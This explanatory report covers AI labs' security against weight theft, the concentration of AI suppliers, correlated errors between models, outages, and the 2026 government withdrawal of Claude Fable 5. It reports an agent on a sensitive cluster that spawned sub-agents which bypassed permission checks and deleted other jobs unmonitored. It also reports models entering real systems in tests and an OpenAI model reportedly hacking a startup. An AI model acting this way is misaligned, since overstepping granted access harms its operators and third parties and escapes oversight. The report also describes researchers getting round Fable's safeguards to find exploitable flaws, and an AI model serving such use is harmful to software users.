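OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ties protections to what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework lists types of security control but doesn't use RAND's levels, so outsiders can map it to them only loosely. A "High" rating describes how dangerous a model is and doesn't show which thieves OpenAI can stop. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though new models could pose a high risk.

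Google's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is easier to compare. Its February 2025 version recommended security roughly equal to RAND's level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Google made these recommendations for frontier developers generally, and argued that the protections would do much less good if only some companies adopted them. RAND does not expect level 2 security to stop criminal syndicates, so that level now looks low for a model with strong hacking abilities.

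### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December, the Financial Times called OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered even SL-3 far too low against an adversary like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI's dangers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying they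 "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This reply is the only public indication of who carried out the assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the scale. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not verify the Financial Times' report.

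If Anthropic is right about the lack of access, the assessments could be too harsh or too generous. Outside reviewers can't easily count the company's independent layers of security or check who can approve access to the weights. They might miss defences the company keeps secret, or give it credit for rules its staff ignore. It is also unclear when the reviews took place, which company was below level 3, and what either company lacked. The reported findings don't cover Google, Meta or xAI.

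The claim that a capable state could break in has better support, because Anthropic had already admitted it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said the company's protections were designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It called sophisticated insiders, and states combining several previously unknown flaws, "out of scope". It added that no frontier developer met the higher standard of protecting against them, though Anthropic was well placed to judge only its own protections.

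ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic listed ten controls protecting its weights but redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Hiding the details from attackers is reasonable. It also means that outsiders can't judge how close the company is to level 3.

Other estimates, including the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also place frontier companies at about level 3. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether they fully reach it. This matters because level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, which are more common threats than a top-priority operation by a foreign government.

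### Anthropic's hardening effort

In early April 2026, before most of that year's incidents became public, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using many more AI agents, and Anthropic was adding computing infrastructure quickly.

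Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so not all of them were protecting model weights. Some researchers also moved from training models to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work. Most teams had done so by early summer.

The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had approved it, required internal services to confirm each other's identity, and retired old shared systems. With fewer accounts holding permanent access, an intruder who takes over an employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. The block on outgoing traffic makes it harder for an intruder who does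 reach them to steal them.

An incident in the August risk report shows why agents worried the security team. As ai.rud.is describes it, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster holding very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of this only because of the deletions, since its automatic monitoring did not cover this employee's use. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. RAND had human insiders in mind, but an AI company also has to limit what its own agents can reach.

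Anthropic added controls that would very likely have prevented this incident, but as of August its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover everyone who worked on sensitive clusters. No public evidence shows how much the whole effort improved Anthropic's position on RAND's scale. The reviews that the Financial Times described may have taken place before or after that effort.

### Why isolation slows research

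Anthropic interrupted product work for a few months, but the measures needed at level 4 would slow research permanently. RAND warned that this level reduces productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Rosen made the same point about isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access.

Models are hard to protect because researchers constantly use them. They train them further, compare versions and look for faults. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data. Locking these models away would protect them well but remove much of their value to the company.

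A researcher who wants to try new open-source software in an experiment can normally do so within a few minutes. At level 4, the system runs only approved software whose origin is documented, so someone may have to check it first. At level 5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair an urgent fault in the service. A single day's delay matters little, but delays add up because AI research consists of thousands of small experiments, each of which depends on earlier results.

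Several of RAND's specialists wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A well-designed interface makes such a limit more practical because it lets many researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights.

A finished model is also easier to isolate than one still in development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data centre that runs models but does not train them, with one-way data links and strictly separated parts. RAND believes companies could build one with proven technology. But its software would be fixed and its connections limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and trials. It would not suit a laboratory that changes its models every day.

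Competition makes the remaining burden of security harder to accept. A company that slows its research to improve security may lose customers to one that doesn't, while much of the benefit goes to other people whom a theft of its models would have harmed. Anthropic used a similar argument when it made some of its promises depend on what its competitors do.

A legal requirement would reduce this disadvantage among the companies it covered. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals published after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asks governments to make frontier developers secure their systems. Rosen also wants the US government to give companies expert help and classified information about threats. Companies can't easily buy either, and RAND had also expected them to need government help at level 5.

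### Why a theft would do more harm than in 2024

A stolen model is now a much better tool for hacking. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking ability.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into. The models ran with their safeguards off, as a thief could run a stolen copy. Stealing a model might give the thief an advantage only until open-weight models caught up.

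Better hacking models could also help outsiders break into the AI companies themselves. RAND's estimates described what each group of attackers could do in 2024. If a criminal group can now use a model to find flaws that once required a state's resources, the measures RAND listed for level 3 may no longer stop it. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, as Anthropic does with its sandboxes. But in its August report, Anthropic expected attackers' abilities to improve faster than companies' defences, and predicted that weights would become more attractive to thieves as developers blocked easier ways of copying or misusing their models.

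Thieves could also steal the cryptographic discoveries made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems that encrypt data. Mehta wrote that, according to US officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

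Limits on outgoing data would do little to protect such a finding, because a description of it could be tiny compared with a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) addresses a similar problem, how to protect the methods used to build AI. It identifies 44 routes of attack. It also proposes a separate set of five levels, because a person can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation or learn them from a glance at a screen.

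The National Security Agency said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies urged organisations to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Switching can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Whether those messages stay private depends a lot on how well two companies at about level 3 keep their findings secret.

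## 2025 to 2026: how concentrated AI development is, and what has failed together

The damage from a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic depends on how many organisations rely on the company and whether anything else can replace it. By September 2026 the two companies received about 86 per cent of what businesses spent on AI models through an API. Many customers already pay both. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, several developers rent computers from the same cloud companies, and the US government can order any American developer to withdraw a model.

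### The most capable models and who pays for them

The number of suppliers a customer can choose from depends on what the customer needs a model to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5, released that June, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A customer who wanted the best model for that work had one possible supplier, whereas dozens of models could summarise a meeting.

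In its annual report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026), the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 55 per cent of API spending, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the company's success. 岳 (2026) reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Menlo drew on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers.

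Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The index is close to 0 for a market of many tiny companies and 10,000 for a monopoly. The three largest shares in Menlo's figures give 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, and the remaining 5 per cent can add at most 25. A year earlier, when the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent, the same sum was 2,770. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

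In the earlier example of 100 organisations, the standard deviation of the number stopped is √(0.0099 × index). This is 6.3 with the 2026 shares, compared with 4.4 for five equal suppliers and 9.9 for a single supplier.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,070 |
| The same, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | At least 2,770 |
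| Main platform for building AI agents, August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | At least 1,770 |
| US business spending on open-weight models, 2026 | Moonshot 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai 11% | About 4,130 |
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |

The third row comes from *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), which reports a survey of 162 companies on which platform they mainly used to run agents. Anthropic came well behind OpenAI and Google. Anthropic can lead in one market and trail in the other because a company can pay for Claude while organising its agents with another company's software.

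Because of open-weight models, concentration also depends on whether it is measured by usage or spending. Menlo found that these models accounted for 19 per cent of American businesses' usage but 4 per cent of spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $0.70 for closed models. If companies' shares of closed-model usage match their shares of closed-model spending, an index based on usage is roughly 3,000. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic charges more than its competitors, so the true figure is probably lower.

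Even 3,000 overstates the risk of an outage. Moonshot's 61 per cent share makes the open-weight market look as concentrated as the closed one, but many companies can run its published models, and their copies would keep working if Moonshot shut down. The same share can still mean a large risk of shared error, because a hidden flaw in the weights would affect every copy.

AI spending is also concentrated among a few customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analysed payments by American businesses through Ramp, an expense-management company. One per cent of these businesses provided 80 per cent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them were venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. A typical firm in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent about $16. An outage would hit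 the top 1 per cent hardest, and reach much of the economy mainly through the products those firms sell.

### Clouds and chips

Cloud computing is less concentrated than the market for models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61 per cent of the cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Their share had been rising slowly and reached 63 per cent a year earlier, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. It then fell as spending grew by 55 per cent and newer companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic, entered the top ten.

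These figures cover all cloud customers, so they understate how much AI developers share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude and also develop their own models. A business that buys models from two developers through one cloud account still depends on a single company for the login system, the network and the data centre.

Competing chip designers, including Nvidia and Google, depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for their most advanced chips. If TSMC stopped production, installed chips would keep working, so the immediate effect would be a shortage of new capacity. That would still matter to an industry that is expanding quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

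AI chips are also concentrated in a few places. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that just over 60 large data centers, some still under construction, had capacity equal to 27 per cent of what was in use worldwide. While a fire or power cut at one site would affect a small part of the total, an American law or government order could affect most of it.

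### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using different models protects against errors. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same answer. This excludes agreement that arises because both models are accurate.

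On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had ten choices, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

More accurate models had more errors in common. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies agreement of about 60 per cent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a basic design added 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

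A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which would have made them a particularly poor pair for a customer seeking variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

The researchers also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable for the job, so their low ratings may have been correct, but an applicant rejected by one firm could not count on another firm's model to give a different rating.

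Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that wrong answers were correlated between models. Goel and others (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Part of the effect could come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error. All these studies used models older than the ones businesses rely on in late 2026, and multiple-choice questions are quite different from the long tasks that agents now do.

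Some more recent evidence comes from Irregular's faulty tests, in which models from four competing developers all entered real systems, although Google's and one of Anthropic's stopped when they identified the target as real.

### What a second provider is good for

A second provider can keep an organisation working when the first one fails, or check the first one's answers. The correlated errors mainly make it less useful as a check. Suppose a company has two models read each document and sends only their disagreements to a person. If both models are wrong about 5 per cent of documents, and give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, 3 per cent of documents will pass with an undetected error. If they gave the same wrong answer only one-third of the time, as expected by chance, the figure would be 1.7 per cent. A check by a person, or by ordinary software that works in a different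 way, may be more useful than a third model.

Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may be able to use one service when the other is down, unless both stop at the same time. In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 per cent paid for AI from any company. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, about half of those paying for AI. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) also concluded from Ramp's data that businesses moved easily between developers as models and prices changed.

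Switching models is easier over several months than in an hour. Of the 75 companies in Marshall's survey that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 had made them their main platform. Even if such a company already paid for a second account, its staff would have to connect the second model to the same data, give it the right permissions and test that it followed the same instructions properly before the company could switch in an emergency.

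The backup may also run out of capacity. If Anthropic's service failed and all its API customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would have to handle about 2.8 times its usual business, measured by spending (86 ÷ 31). If only a third of them moved, the increase would be about 60 per cent. Computing demand would rise less than spending, because Anthropic charges higher prices. But few companies keep that many expensive chips idle, so one developer's outage could slow another's service.

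### Outages at one company and at several

The ordinary outages of 2025 included both kinds of failure. On 10 June, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT worked badly or not at all for more than ten hours. Anyone with an account at another AI developer could use that company's service instead.

On 20 October, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions, in Virginia, disrupted many companies for about 15 hours, including Perplexity, an AI search service. On 18 November, a file grew too large for the software at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their users. For about three hours, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude, so keeping one as a backup for the other did not help them. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Cloudflare for their websites, though their models and data centres had no fault in common. An index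 based on the two developers' market shares would not have captured this shared dependence.

These three outages happened without an attack, and each ended within a day. A government order caused the longest interruption to a leading model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export-control rules to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said its other models would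 stay available.

A report by Amazon researchers led to the shutdown. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team reportedly raised the matter with the White House. Amazon sells Claude and runs data centres for Anthropic, but it also develops competing models.

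Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It later tested other models, including two from OpenAI, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, turning Fable off did little to stop attackers from doing what the report described. But Anthropic's tests don't show what else the technique might have unlocked, and the government had reason to be careful with a three-day-old model that shared its core with Mythos.

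On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

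Anthropic did not say how many users were affected. Most could easily switch to an older Claude model or another developer's, and few businesses could have built anything important on Fable in three days. A withdrawal a year after release would be much more disruptive. Mythos partners were worse off because, according to Anthropic, no other model was as good at their work. They lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had.

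The order applied to one company, but the same power covers every American developer. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer. A European hospital that uses Claude, with GPT as its backup, has two suppliers subject to the same government. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could also cut off only foreign customers, who would then have less help from American businesses in getting it reversed.

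### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the export controls (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

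In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. It still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The designation targeted defence work, and ordinary customers kept their access. Defence users could turn to other developers, but they would have to rebuild and retest anything they had built with Claude. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer that hosts its model has that ability, so the argument could apply to any of them. It would not apply to a copy of an open-weight model running on the Pentagon's own computers,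 although the Pentagon would still have to trust the developer's training.

| Disruption | Duration | Who lost access | Could they switch? | Extent of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | Over 10 hours | Many of OpenAI's users | Yes, to another developer | One company |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Users of many companies' services | Only to services that did not need the same region | Shared |
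| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Many users of ChatGPT, Claude and other websites | Not from ChatGPT to Claude | Shared |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days | All its users | Yes, to older or rival models | One company, by government order |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 14 days or more | A small group of partners | Not to an equally capable model | One company, by government order |
| Pentagon designation, 2026 | Still in force in mid-November | Defence users | Yes, with work to rebuild systems | One company, by government decision |

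### What financial regulators say

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that many financial firms relied on a small number of AI suppliers. It was concerned that a supplier's failure could disrupt several firms at once, and that firms using similar models might trade in similar ways, which could make a market fall worse. Kim and colleagues' findings strengthen the second concern because they suggest that banks could behave alike even with models from different companies.

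The European Union can already supervise technology companies that banks depend on. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, financial supervisors can designate a supplier as critical and then inspect it and recommend changes. Their first list of 19 companies, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025.

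Supervising cloud providers covers some of the risk, since an outage like Amazon's would also stop AI services. Such supervision would not have helped with the Fable withdrawal, when the clouds were working normally. Banks must also plan how to leave a supplier they use for important work, and a supervisor could ask them to show that the plan works by running on their second model for a day.

### Should defenders have open-weight models?

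Hugging Face's leaders drew a different lesson from the attack on their company. Fatimah reports that co-founder Clément Delangue said the attacker's sophistication had made them suspect it came from a frontier developer. Such a victim may have to ask for help from the company whose model is attacking it. *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Thomas Wolf, another co-founder, as saying that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes" and can't wait for a "vetted application program".

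Hugging Face's experience supports this. During the attack, a hosted model's safeguards got in the company's way, but a Z.ai model it ran on its own computers didn't. Anthropic's account of Fable explains why this keeps happening. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety against dangerous ones. Many of the requests within that margin come from defenders.

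Publishing a model gives attackers the same freedom. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, another Z.ai model, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by analysing patches that had not yet reached users. Delivering patches faster would reduce this danger, but many organisations take weeks to install them.

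Anthropic took the opposite approach with Mythos 5. It considered the model "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", gave it to selected defenders, and relied on classifiers and monitoring that work only while Anthropic hosts the model. In Anthropic's own tests, however, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce the demonstration that led to Fable's withdrawal, so this approach has limits.

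The two sides disagree more about how soon models like Mythos should be released with open weights than about today's open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Hugging Face defended itself with a model somewhat behind the frontier. An organisation can install such a model and test it on its own records before it is attacked, which gives it most of what Wolf wants without anyone publishing a more dangerous model. This may stop being enough if attackers routinely have the best models and defenders don't.

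### Supervision and restricted access

Treating the largest AI companies as critical suppliers would give customers some protection they can't easily get for themselves. A supervisor could require developers to reveal which clouds and contractors they share, keep old models available for a minimum time, and warn customers before a planned withdrawal. Businesses can ask for the same things in contracts, but a small business has little bargaining power with a company that holds 55 per cent of the market.

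The usual objection to rules, that they favour established companies, is weaker here because a supplier becomes critical only when many others depend on it. Darren Kimura raised that objection to OpenAI's proposals in California. A more serious objection is that governments can cause failures as well as prevent them, as the June withdrawal showed.

Clearer rules for such orders would help. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for scoring methods of getting around safeguards. The draft scores each method on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the method in Amazon's report would have scored low on new ability. A government using such a scale might have asked for a fix before ordering a shutdown. Anthropic, which has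 an interest in avoiding another shutdown, also wants lawmakers to turn the rules into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

Keeping the most dangerous models in few hands can reduce the risk of theft, but it makes the remaining suppliers harder to replace, as the Mythos partners found. A government could reduce that problem by letting two developers' restricted models serve the same defenders, so that they would still have one if they lost the other. It would also have to make sure the defenders used their lead, because a repair does little good until it reaches users, as the Firefox test showed.
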